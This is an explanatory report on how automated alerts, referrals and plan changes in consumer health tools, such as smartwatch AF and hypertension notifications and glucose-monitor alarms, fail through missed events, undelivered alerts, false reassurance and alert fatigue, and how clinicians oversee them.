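# Automated alerts, referrals and exercise changes in consumer health AI: how they fail and how they are overseen

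## What counts as an automated safety-critical action

People use consumer health tools such as smartwatches, glucose apps, coaching apps and health chatbots at home, without a clinician present. Much of what these tools do is record-keeping. Before any clinician has looked at the case, some also warn the user about a possible illness, refer the user to a doctor, notify a relative, or change an exercise or treatment plan.

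The most familiar example is the Apple Watch's irregular heartbeat notification. The watch checks its wearer's pulse from time to time, usually while the wearer is still. If the beats are irregular in a way that suggests atrial fibrillation (AF), a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat out of step with the lower ones, and further readings show the same pattern, the watch notifies the wearer before anyone with medical training has seen the readings. Apple's support page advises anyone who gets a notification and has no AF diagnosis to talk to a doctor. The notification matters because untreated AF can lead to heart failure or to clots that cause strokes.

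### From the sensor to the response

The watch's alert process has six steps. The first is sensing, in which the watch collects tachograms, short records of the spacing between heartbeats. (In a chatbot, the conversation takes the place of sensing.) In the inference step, an algorithm classes each tachogram as regular or irregular. A threshold then sets how much evidence is enough to trigger an alert. According to the American College of Cardiology, the watch checks about every two hours, checks more often once it has found an irregular reading, and notifies the wearer if five or six tachograms within 48 hours are irregular. The fourth step is the action, here a message that includes advice. The message must then reach someone (delivery), and that person must respond sensibly (human response).

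Most of this chain matches the model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which names four classes of function that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A system can automate each to a different degree. The watch automates the first three fully and the fourth only in part, since the wearer still has to ring the clinic. The model describes systems with a human operator, but a wearer who is asleep is not operating the watch, so delivery and response should be separate links in the chain.

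An error at any link can cause harm. The watch checks for AF only intermittently, so it can miss an episode between checks. The algorithm may flag an irregular rhythm that is not AF. A short episode may never reach the threshold. The advice may be too mild for someone with chest pain. Low Power Mode switches off all heart notifications, so the wearer is not told even when the inference is correct. A correct message that reaches the wearer can still lead to harm if they dismiss it or change a medicine without asking a doctor, which Apple expressly warns against.

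In *VitalAgent*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran a research prototype on 90.2 hours of recorded heart signals from 69 people and counted how many of the 47 episodes of AF passed each step from detection to a new alert. The version using their most accurate detector flagged at least one ten-second window in all 47. It then required three such windows in a row with strong evidence, and 33 episodes met that test. Eleven of the other 14 lasted less than 30 seconds, so they could not have met it. Only 12 of the 33 produced a new alert. The software suppressed alerts for the other 21 because an earlier alert from the same recording was still open.

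The detector therefore caught every episode, but the alerting system issued no new alert for 35 of them. A missing second alert matters little to someone who has already arranged to see a doctor, but it may matter a good deal to someone who dismissed the first. The recordings can't be used to measure this effect, because no wearer was there to respond to the alerts.

### The definition and its neighbours

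An automated safety-critical action is a step that software takes without a clinician reviewing it first, and that could lead to serious harm if the software gets it wrong or fails to take it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a human used to do. In consumer health, often no human did the task before. For example, nurses did not take a healthy person's pulse every two hours for a year. The fair comparison for a watch is therefore sometimes a clinician's judgement and sometimes no monitoring at all, and the same tool can look good or poor depending on which is used.

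Displaying a number falls outside the definition. A screen that shows a pulse of 118 leaves the inference, the threshold and the decision to the reader. A wrong number can still do damage, but the software has not told anybody what to do about it. (US wellness policy, in FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), separates displayed values from alerts that prompt clinical action in much the same way.)

Answering a question usually doesn't count as an automated safety-critical action either. The answer to "What are the symptoms of AF?", for example, is the same for everyone. Zhu and colleagues' prototype makes a similar distinction between answering questions when the user asks and monitoring and sending alerts when new data come in. But who starts the exchange is only a rough guide, because a conversation the user starts can still end with the system giving them an instruction.

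The third neighbouring category is support for a clinician's decision. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), certain software that makes recommendations to a health care professional is not regulated as a medical device, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and does not rely primarily on it. FDA does not accept that condition as met for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. Software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. This legal test and the practical definition above share the same rationale, that a patient cannot be expected to check the software's work.

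*From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI agent for remote patient monitoring that sorts the vital signs of patients at home by urgency and passes urgent cases to clinicians. When a patient has long-standing hypertension, a clinician learns nothing new from a fixed rule that fires whenever blood pressure exceeds 140, but can assess an alert that reports a 50-point swing in 24 hours. The clinician may disagree with the alert and do nothing, but a watch wearer who gets a warning with no details is in a much weaker position to disagree.

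### Four kinds of action

The first kind is alerting the user, as the watch does. Withings' *Irregular heart rhythm detected* describes another watch that follows the same steps on a different schedule. An algorithm analyses the pulse every ten minutes, and the watch notifies the user if the rhythm is irregular.

Referring the user to care means telling them whether to see a doctor, go to an emergency department, or wait. One message can both alert and refer, as the Withings notice does by suggesting that the user record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a direct measurement of the heart's electrical activity, and then talk to a doctor.

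Software can also alert someone else, such as a relative, a clinic or an emergency service. One of FDA's examples of a wellness function is an app that reports unhealthy eating to a family member. For most users, an error in that report would not be safety-critical, whereas an error in a call to an ambulance would be.

In the last kind of action, the software changes the user's exercise or treatment, for instance tomorrow's training load or a dose. Unlike an alert or a referral, which has no effect until the user acts on it, a changed plan takes effect unless somebody notices and stops it.

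### Where a qualified human can stand

Some steps take effect only after a qualified person approves them. Others take effect at once, and a qualified person either checks all or some of the cases later or does not review them at all. Strictly, a step that a clinician must approve first is not an automated safety-critical action, but the same product can move from one arrangement to another.

Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals is an example of such a move. Software from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, says a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 gets a retrospective review. A Doctronic co-founder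 told Fortune (2026) that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and the company then samples 10% at random. These accounts imply different amounts of checking, although both fit the description "a doctor reviews the first 250". The pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing renewals, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported on the pilot's first five months.

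Human review can also come at different points for different tasks within one product. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for coordinating care, has three levels: software only drafts, a human approves each step, or software acts alone on defined, low-risk administrative work. Near-misses or odd patterns of agreement automatically return the work to human review.

Some systems are reviewed while they act, rather than before or after. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a physician watched live as each of 100 clinic patients chatted with AMIE, a conversational AI from Google. The physician could interrupt if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, if the chat caused marked distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the same physician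 went through the conversation with the patient and corrected errors. No supervisor had to stop a chat. Patients read each message before anyone had approved it, so this was not review before action, but the physician could correct an error within minutes rather than days, which limited how long it could do harm.

FDA's definition of a health care professional is a reasonable minimum standard for a qualified reviewer. It covers anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care, including nurses, pharmacists, physical therapists and technologists as well as physicians. The reviewer also needs competence in the subject, the information behind the output, time to read it, and the power to stop or reverse the step. Brodeur and colleagues used board-certified internists and trained them on the stopping rules. Users, their relatives and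 an app's customer-service agents do not qualify.

The doctor whom the watch wearer eventually visits does not review the watch either. That doctor examines the patient, and sees only wearers who received a notification and acted on it. Wearers whom the watch missed do not see the doctor unless they come in for another reason.

Even simple software can operate without clinical review. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) grades medical agents on three levels and finds that no current system fully reaches the highest, where software runs an entire clinical workflow with minimal oversight. A watch notification is far simpler, yet no clinician confirms it. Review can also lapse without anyone deciding to remove it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) covers diagnostic software in sub-Saharan Africa, including systems whose outputs people may act on without mandatory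 review, and argues that responsibility becomes unclear whether the review is missing "by design or by default".

### How accurate is the tool?

A tool can fail to act when the dangerous condition is present (a missed event, or false negative) or act when it is absent (a false alarm, or false positive). Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people use a tool and 10 of them have the condition.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
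|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the person | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Tool does not flag the person | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 17, or 47%. A user who has just received an alert cares most about positive predictive value, which, unlike the other two, depends on how common the condition is among the tool's users. If only 2 people in 100 have the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity give 16 correct flags and 98 false ones among 1,000 users, and the positive predictive value falls to 14%.

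That change in prevalence is realistic. Apple, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, says that about 9% of people aged 65 and over and about 2% of younger people have AF. Apple also says that its notifications are not for people already diagnosed with AF, so the share of intended users with undiagnosed AF should be lower still.

The unit of counting matters as much. In Zhu and colleagues' prototype, the best detector had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 86.6% for ten-second windows. AF was present in about 6% of the windows with a known label, so only about a third of the flagged windows contained it. The 30-second rule removed most of those errors and left roughly one false alert per five hours of monitoring. But only 12 of 47 AF episodes led to a new alert, so the same system's sensitivity was 26% when counted by episode. Both sensitivity figures are correct,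 but a buyer who saw only the 99.8% would expect the system to send an alert for nearly every episode.

### Hard cases

A chatbot that tells a user with a numb arm and slurred speech to "go to the emergency department" is taking a safety-critical action, even though it is answering a question. The reply counts because it applies to one person's symptoms and names a next step, and a wrong reply could be fatal. "You can wait until Monday" is also a referral, and researchers have tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on the choice between the two. A general list of stroke symptoms would count only as an answer, even though a frightened reader might act on it.

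A coaching app that shortens tomorrow's run from ten kilometres to six is harder to classify. For a healthy runner who slept badly, the worst outcome of an error is an unnecessarily easy training day, so the change is automated without being safety-critical. But an app that can lower a training load can generally raise one too, and some of its users will have heart disease or be recovering from an injury. It makes more sense to judge the function as a whole than a single change, based on how it could harm its likely users if it went wrong. By that test, an app that sets the training load for a cardiac patient is safety-critical, while one that only shortens sessions for healthy adults is not. It also matters whether the app proposes the change or makes it automatically, since a proposal gives the runner a chance to object.

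The definition also includes the absence of a step, such as when a tool gives no alert. Not every silence can count, because then even a bathroom scale would be taking a safety-critical action whenever it gave no warning of a heart attack. But some must, because people may fail to act when no prompt comes. FDA describes such errors of omission by professionals as one result of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. A consumer with no training seems at least as likely to make that error.

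A workable rule is to count a missing alert as a failed action when the tool is meant to monitor for that condition. A watch's AF feature fails in this sense if it misses AF. The same watch does not fail if it gives no alert during a heart attack, because Apple states that it cannot detect one. Wearers may still assume that it can, so Apple tells people who feel unwell to talk to a doctor whether or not they have received a notification.

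The rule also applies when a system raises no alert, even if a clinician seems to be in charge. The triage agent in *From Days to Minutes* detected 97.5% of emergencies. If clinicians read only the cases that such an agent ranks as urgent, its low ranking of the other 2.5% of emergencies becomes the final decision without review.

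## Missed events and false reassurance

A month without an alert may mean that the user is well, that the tool failed to detect a condition, or that it detected one but failed to get the alert to the user. Nobody can tell which from the lack of an alert alone. Either failure does more harm if the user takes having no alerts as proof of good health and skips a check-up.

Each problem needs a different fix, because a louder alarm won't help if the algorithm never detected the condition, and improving the algorithm won't help if the phone has muted the alert. Even when both work as designed, a user can take too much reassurance from a month without alerts.

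### How the Apple Watch misses hypertension

Hypertension (chronic high blood pressure) can lead to heart attacks, strokes and kidney failure. People rarely feel it, so a wearer has few other clues when the watch sends no alert. The FDA cleared Apple's hypertension notification in September 2025 for adults aged 22 and over who are not pregnant and have not been diagnosed with hypertension.

According to Apple's validation paper (2025), the watch estimates risk from photoplethysmography (PPG), an optical signal that follows changes in blood volume under the skin. It does not measure blood pressure. The watch records 60 seconds of PPG about every two hours, and the software uses only samples taken while the wearer is awake and sitting still. One model, trained on PPG signals alone, extracts features from each sample. A set of simpler models, trained on data from people who also measured their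 blood pressure with home cuffs, turns those features into a risk score. The software averages the scores over 30 days and notifies the wearer if the average crosses a threshold. Then a new 30-day window begins.

A lower threshold would catch more people with hypertension but also alert more people without it. Apple chose its threshold to keep false alarms down. The *Review Summary* (2026) from PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, reports that the validation study's targets were 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so the feature could have missed seven in ten people with hypertension and still passed.

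For that study, Apple enrolled 2,229 adults without a diagnosis of hypertension, some with no known risk factors and others at raised risk. They were to wear the watch for at least 12 hours a day for 30 days and take cuff readings at home every morning and evening. An average upper (systolic) reading of 130 or more, or an average lower (diastolic) reading of 80 or more, counted as hypertension. Of those enrolled, 1,863 supplied enough usable data.

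| Average home blood pressure (mm Hg) | People | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 | 924 |
| Elevated: 120 to 129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 | 255 |
| Stage 1 hypertension: 130 to 134, or 80 to 84 | 304 | 90 | 214 |
| Stage 2 hypertension: 135 or more, or 85 or more | 281 | 151 | 130 |

The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%, which Apple's paper rounds up to "nearly half". It sent no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%. It did better on more severe cases, but still missed 46% of them. More than half of the false alarms went to people whose blood pressure was above normal, and who might still benefit from talking to a doctor.

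Sensitivity could well be lower in ordinary use. Nearly half of the people with hypertension in the study had stage 2, and Apple had deliberately recruited some participants at raised risk. If undiagnosed hypertension is milder among ordinary wearers, the watch will miss more than 59% of it. Folmsbee, who works in primary care in Chicago, adds in *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?* that Apple's paper does not explain where the participants came from or whether they took their readings correctly. Folmsbee also asks whether participants could see the notifications, but this matters less because the algorithm needs the full 30 days of data before it can produce one.

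The absence of a notification can mean that the watch had too little data to reach a result, according to FDA's (2025) clearance summary. PMDA's count of the same study, which differs slightly from Apple's (243 of 589 people with hypertension alerted), includes 15 people with hypertension who had too little data. A wearer who takes the watch off for most of the day could go months without a real assessment and see nothing unusual.

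The watch makes a new assessment every 30 days, but repeated assessments probably miss many of the same people. If each 30-day window had an independent 41% chance of detecting hypertension, six windows would catch 96% of people who have it. On the same assumption, specificity would fall to about 62%. The windows are almost certainly not independent, because specificity was still 86.4% when Apple tested six windows spread over two years. Most people without hypertension who had no false alarm in the first month had none in the later windows either. Misses probably repeat in the same way, so a person whose pulse signal the algorithm classifies as normal in January will tend to get the same result in June. Sensitivity over six windows would show whether this happens, but FDA's summary doesn't report it.

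### How much silence tells the wearer

In a research letter published online in JAMA on 9 February 2026, Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues estimated how likely a wearer is to have hypertension with or without an alert. HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* reports that they used 3,983 participants from a national health survey of 2017 to 2020. The participants represented the 127 million US adults who could use the feature, who were aged 22 or over, not pregnant, not on blood pressure medicine and unaware of having hypertension. The researchers then applied Apple's accuracy figures to this population.

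An alert would be correct 69.1% of the time, and the absence of an alert would be correct 79.0% of the time. Together, these figures imply that about 30% of this population had hypertension without knowing it. Telling everyone in the population that they didn't have hypertension would therefore be correct about 70% of the time, so the absence of an alert is only nine percentage points more accurate than assuming, without any test, that a person doesn't have it.

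Silence is worth least to older wearers. In the survey, 45% of eligible adults aged 60 and over had undiagnosed hypertension. For 1,000 such people, Apple's sensitivity and specificity give these results:

| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 185 | 42 | 227 |
| No alert | 265 | 508 | 773 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

In this group of 1,000 people, 450 have hypertension. The watch alerts 227 people, of whom 185 have hypertension, so an alert raises the probability from 45% to 81%. Of the 773 who get no alert, 265 have hypertension, which is more than the watch detects, so the absence of an alert lowers the probability only to 34%.

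Likelihood ratios explain why an alert is much more informative than silence. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of having the condition, so a result with a ratio of 1 carries no information. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives the ratio as 5.35 for an alert (the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate) and 0.64 for silence (the share of cases missed divided by the specificity). These ratios are the same for every group, and only the starting odds differ. For a group with a 45% probability of hypertension, the starting odds are about 0.82 to 1. An alert raises them to 4.4 to 1, a probability of 81%, and silence lowers them to 0.52 to 1, a probability of 34%.

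For adults under 30, the probability of having hypertension is 14% before the watch gives any result. An alert raises it to 47%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to 10%. Among 1,000 adults in this age group, the watch would correctly alert about 58, miss about 82 and falsely alert about 66. A young wearer who gets an alert is therefore still slightly more likely not to have hypertension than to have it. Older wearers who get no alert still have a one in three chance of having hypertension.

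The estimates also differ between ethnic groups. The University of Utah, where several of the researchers work, reports in *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* that an alert raises the probability of undiagnosed hypertension from 36% to 75% for non-Hispanic Black adults, while no alert lowers it to 26%. For Hispanic adults, an alert raises it from 24% to 63%, and no alert lowers it to 17%. A Black wearer who gets no alert is thus slightly more likely to have undiagnosed hypertension than a Hispanic adult who has never worn the watch. These gaps come from how common undiagnosed hypertension is in each group. They aren't evidence that the sensor works worse on darker skin, and Apple reports no clinically meaningful difference by skin tone.

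Assuming the same sensitivity and specificity for every group reproduces the published probabilities, but Apple's own data suggest that both differ between groups. After adjustment for other characteristics, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in people aged 60 and over, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. For the older group, the absence of an alert is therefore probably a little more reassuring than the 34% implies, and an alert a little less reliable than the 81% implies. Sensitivity was also higher in Hispanic participants than in others.

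The evidence that the feature works equally well for Asian participants is weaker than Apple's wording suggests. Apple concludes that performance was on a par after adjusting for their lower age and body weight, but the adjusted sensitivity for everyone else was 1.42 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.35). That range is compatible with equal performance, but also with the feature detecting less than half as large a share of hypertension cases among Asian people as among everyone else.

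### Alerts that never arrive

Hypertension causes damage over years, so an alert that arrives a day late does little harm. Blood sugar can become dangerous much faster. Many people with diabetes wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that measures glucose in the fluid between cells and sends readings to a phone or a separate receiver. If the reading is too low or too high, an alarm should sound, including at night.

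FDA (2025) warned on 5 February that some users of these monitors, insulin pumps and other diabetes devices had not received or had not heard alerts on their smartphones. A missed alert can lead to severe low or high blood sugar, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous state in which the body lacks the insulin to use blood sugar for energy) and death. FDA did not say how many people had missed alerts or been harmed, so the warning does not show how common the problem is.

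Ordinary phone use can cause a user to miss an alert. A user may turn on "do not disturb", deny the app permission to send notifications, or leave the app unopened for so long that the phone puts it into "deep sleep". Wireless earphones or a car's audio system can change the alert volume or block the sound. An update to the phone's operating system may not work with the medical app. In each case the sensor and its algorithm can be working perfectly, as they can on an Apple Watch in Low Power Mode.

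FDA advises users to check their alert settings at least once a month, and again after any update or new accessory. It also advises them to turn off automatic operating system updates until the device's manufacturer confirms that the new version is compatible. This is sensible, but updates also fix security flaws, so waiting may leave a phone unprotected for longer. The advice also makes users responsible for finding a fault that has no visible signs, and with monthly checks an alarm could stay muted for nearly four weeks. FDA says it is working with manufacturers to have them test phone settings continuously, which would take some of this burden off users.

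The medical app itself can also be faulty. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* describes a design error in Dexcom's G7 and ONE+ glucose apps, which the manufacturer wrote to users about in July 2025. The app was supposed to raise a "Sensor Failed" alert when the hardware or firmware of the sensor's transmitter failed. Instead it ended the session, stopped reporting glucose values and showed a "Start Sensor" screen or a "No active sensor" message, without alerting the user. Someone who was asleep would not know that they had no glucose readings and no low-glucose alarm until they woke and opened the app.

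The FDA put this recall in its most serious category, although it had no reports of injury or death linked to the fault. Dexcom required users to update the app, and the faulty versions stopped working after 20 August 2025. A compulsory update is more reliable than a letter, which people may not read. But users who missed the deadline lost the app's alarms until they updated, so Dexcom had to reach them before the cut-off.

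The missing alert was a safeguard meant to report that monitoring had stopped. A more robust version is a loss-of-signal alarm, which sounds whenever no valid reading has arrived for a set time, whether the cause is a transmitter fault, a flat battery or an ended session. It should keep running until the user deliberately turns monitoring off. The set time should be long enough that brief gaps in the connection don't trigger the alarm, because frequent alarms will soon annoy people into silencing it.

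Self-tests address the other kind of failure, in which readings arrive but the app cannot deliver the warning. An app can check its notification permission, volume and audio output, and can ask the user to confirm that they heard a test alarm after an update. The user's confirmation is needed because software can verify that it sent a sound to a pair of headphones, but not that anyone is wearing them.

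A second way to deliver alerts helps if it does not share the first one's weak points. Dexcom's separate receiver can also display alerts, and phone settings do not affect it. But the receiver's speaker can break, and neither device can show new glucose values if the transmitter dies. The most useful backup is therefore a second device that also sounds an alarm when the signal is lost.

### Users who trust the silence

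Cohen told Healthcare Brew's *Wearable hypertension alerts aren’t meeting their promise, experts say* (2026) that several of her patients had responded to a diagnosis of hypertension with "Well, my watch didn't alert me!" Those patients clearly treated the lack of an alert as evidence about their health. They were still diagnosed, though, and the anecdote does not show whether the lack of an alert delayed any of their visits.

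Cohen and colleagues warn in JAMA that false reassurance may discourage people from having their blood pressure checked with a cuff. This concern is plausible, but their analysis could not measure the effect because it followed no wearers. It combined Apple's accuracy figures with a survey that predates the feature. The 34% figure shows that an older person would be wrong to rely on the absence of an alert, but it doesn't show how many people do so, or how many of them skip a check as a result.

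Researchers could measure false reassurance by switching the feature on for a random half of a group of watch owners and counting how many in each half had their blood pressure checked with a cuff over the next year. They would focus on people with hypertension who got no alert, comparing them with the same kind of people in the other half. Comparing watch owners with everyone else would not isolate the feature's effect, because people who buy health devices may also differ in how often they see a doctor.

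The lack of an alert would harm people who skip an office blood pressure check because of it, but not those who had no intention of going. US guidelines recommend a check every year from the age of 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors. Healthcare Brew cites a 2023 study in which high-quality office measurement correctly identified 71% of people with undiagnosed hypertension. Someone who skips the office visit because their watch hasn't alerted them is replacing a test that finds about 71% of cases with one that finds about 41%. The two figures come from different studies, so the size of the gap is approximate.

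During setup, Apple warns users that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification. The FDA-cleared description of the feature's intended use also says that the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension. PMDA made its approval conditional on Apple working with medical societies to help users and clinicians understand what the feature can do. The weakness of the setup warning is that users read it once, perhaps while tapping through several other screens, and may then go years without a notification.

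One alternative would be a short report at the end of each 30-day window. It could distinguish "too little data to assess" from "no signs found" and remind the user when a cuff check is due. The "too little data" message would be a clear improvement, because users can respond by wearing the watch more. The "no signs found" message is riskier because it might reassure people more than no notice does, even with a warning attached. A company would need to test its wording on users before relying on it.

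### People nobody was testing

Defenders of the feature can reply that, for many wearers, it should be compared with having no test. Apple (2025) concedes that the notifications will not detect every case, but expects them to reach over a million people with undiagnosed hypertension within the first year. At the sensitivity found in the study, the feature would miss about 1.4 million cases for every million it correctly flagged. Those 1.4 million people would be no worse off than before unless getting no alert changed what they did.

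Ordinary care has missed many people. *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* cites a screening of 1.5 million adults in which 32% had never had their blood pressure measured. *Waking up to wearables* (McDonagh, Cross and colleagues, 2026) reports that undiagnosed hypertension has been rising in England for over a decade. Both findings support doing more to find undiagnosed cases, though people who have never had a blood pressure check may also be among the least likely to own a recent Apple Watch.

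Whether the watch does more good than harm depends on how many wearers with hypertension would have found out anyway. In the example above, the watch alerts 185 of the 450 people with hypertension. This calculation assumes that half of the 450 would have had a check this year that found it. If everyone who is alerted follows up, about 93 people learn they have hypertension who would not otherwise have found out this year. Of the 265 people the watch misses, about 133 would have found out through their check. The harm would cancel the benefit if 93 of those 133, or 70%, skipped the check because the watch had not alerted them, which seems unlikely.

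Now suppose that 90% would have had such a check. Only about 19 people would gain from an alert, while about 239 of the missed group could lose by skipping the check. If 8% of those 239 skipped it, the losses would cancel the benefit. So the reply is convincing for people who rarely see a doctor, but much less so for those who go every year. The second group should be advised to keep their appointments whether or not the watch gives an alert.

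The calculations assume that everyone acts on an alert. *Accessibility and usage patterns of wearable devices among Chinese adults*, a study of people using Huawei watches that can monitor blood pressure, offers some indirect support for this assumption. Average monitoring frequency rose with each additional hypertension alert users received, although among people with hypertension it dropped after the seventh. The alerts may have prompted the extra measurements, but people who measured more often may also have given the watch more chances to raise an alert. An observational study cannot separate these two explanations.

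Cohen accepts much of the case for imperfect detectors and uses it to criticise Apple's threshold. She thinks finding more cases of hypertension matters more than avoiding false alerts, because at worst, a false alert leads to a blood pressure check the person should have had anyway. Folmsbee objects that primary care has no room for these visits. In his example, 10 million users with a 20% rate of undiagnosed hypertension would receive 820,000 correct alerts and 640,000 false ones, and those alerted would compete for appointments with people who are already ill.

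A home cuff could ease that conflict. Lin notes that the notification encourages users to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then consult a doctor. If most did so, normal readings would reveal many of the false alarms before anyone booked a visit, and Apple could lower the threshold to miss fewer people. But a lower threshold would add to the queue that worries Folmsbee if most users went straight to the clinic.

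Better sensing could reduce misses without that trade-off. Popular Science's *Smartwatch blood pressure monitoring was okay. AI is making it better* describes a Google system that combines the watch's optical signal with data from its motion sensor, which can pick up the faint vibration of each heartbeat at the wrist. In initial screenings, the system caught more cases of high blood pressure than a standard office cuff reading, but it still missed about a third of cases. The researchers advise against using it in place of a doctor's visit.

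## False alarms and alert fatigue

The dispute between Cohen and Folmsbee over Apple's hypertension threshold is about the follow-up visits that false alarms cause. It doesn't address the effect of repeated false alarms on the same person. People who have learned that an alert usually means nothing may ignore a correct one, and then the detection doesn't help them.

Alert fatigue is a decline in a person's response to alerts, caused by receiving many that are false or useless. A false alarm is an error by the tool, and fatigue develops in the person only after repeated alerts. False alarms can also lead to health anxiety, which tends to make wearers check the watch more often and see more doctors, whereas fatigue makes them stop looking at it.

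Correct alerts can cause fatigue too. If a watch alerts a man every week to atrial fibrillation that his cardiologist has been treating for years, each alert is correct but gives him no useful information. Users could therefore get into the habit of dismissing a tool's alerts even if its positive predictive value were 100%.

To demonstrate alert fatigue, researchers have to show that people respond less as alerts accumulate. If someone responds poorly to their first alert, the cause must be something else, such as disbelief or the price of a doctor's visit.

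### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Suppose one million people wear a watch designed to detect a rare emergency that happens to 100 of them a year. The watch detects 90% of these emergencies, and the average wearer gets one false alarm every 20 years.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Missed events | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 90 | 50,000 | 10 | 0.18% |
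| With a second check | 81 | 500 | 19 | 14% |

In a year, the watch raises 90 true alarms and 50,000 false ones among a million users, or about 556 false alarms for every true one. The ratio is this high because only 100 of those users have an event to detect. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since detecting every event would add only ten true alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one per 11,000 user-years.

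The second row adds another check, which keeps 90% of the true alarms and removes 99% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and 500 false ones, so six out of seven alarms are still false. Missed events rise from 10 to 19. A second check can only do this well if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both use the same noisy pulse signal, the second will tend to confirm the first one's errors.

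Wearers can supply information that their trackers don't collect. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes software that takes an alarm from any health tracker and has a language model ask the wearer about symptoms and circumstances. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of whether the alarm is correct, then alerts the wearer, stays silent or asks another question. Over 60 days, one participant's tracker flagged 47 possible migraines, 29 of them wrongly. The software asked about three questions per alarm, which cut the false alarms to two, while sensitivity fell from 92% to 89%.

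The preprint's evidence is weak because it comes from one person's migraines. It also reports a drop from 61.7% to 12.5% as a 34% reduction, but the reduction is about 80%. The method would suit cardiac arrest less well than migraine, because an unconscious wearer can't answer questions.

An average of one false alarm per user every 20 years is too few to cause alert fatigue. But a watch with ten such functions would raise one every two years, and false alarms probably cluster in the same people, such as those with harmless extra heartbeats. Clinics could receive all 50,000 people even if the watch had only one function.

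### When is an alarm worth raising?

An alarm can be worth raising even when it is probably false, as long as a miss would be much worse. Let p be the probability that the event is really happening, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm costs C_F if there is no event, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Staying silent costs C_M if there is one, an expected p × C_M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when p × C_M is larger than (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to:

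p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a real problem exceeds 1%. This policy would be right even though up to 99 in 100 of the alarms raised near that threshold would be false.

In the illustration above, suppose that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then about 0.1%, and an average alarm from the first check is above it, with a 0.18% probability of being true. The second check is still useful because the alarms it rejects include nine true ones among 49,509, a probability of about 0.018%, which is far below the threshold. Rejecting them is right unless a miss is more than 5,500 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule should therefore use the probability after all the easy checks, rather than the probability from the first sensor.

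Deciding how much weight to give each kind of error is harder than calculating the alert threshold from those weights. A false atrial fibrillation notification may lead to a week of ECG monitoring and some worry, and a false emergency call is considerably more burdensome. The manufacturer sets the threshold, but wearers, clinics and insurers bear most of the burden in both cases.

The rule also leaves out any effect of one alarm on how people respond to later ones. If false alarms make people less likely to respond, a more sensitive tool can help fewer people. Suppose that a tool detects 90% of events but raises so many false alarms that only half of its users respond. It helps in 45% of events. A stricter version that detects 70% of events, and to which 80% of users respond, helps in 56%. The stricter version helps in more events than the first as long as more than about 64% of its users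 respond.

These response rates are invented. Adding the harm from ignored future alarms to C_F would fix the rule, but this requires knowing how much each false alarm lowers the response rate. Almost nobody has measured this for consumer devices.

### What the irregular-rhythm studies found

The largest body of evidence on consumer health alerts concerns atrial fibrillation (AF) notifications, and most of it dates from 2017 to 2021. Manufacturers have changed their products since then, so the results do not show how accurate current products are.

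*Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reports the Apple Heart Study, which recruited Apple Watch owners who said they did not have atrial fibrillation (AF). Anyone who received a notification could have a video consultation and then get an ECG patch by post, to wear for up to a week. *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of much the same design with Fitbit owners in 2020. Each manufacturer funded its own study.

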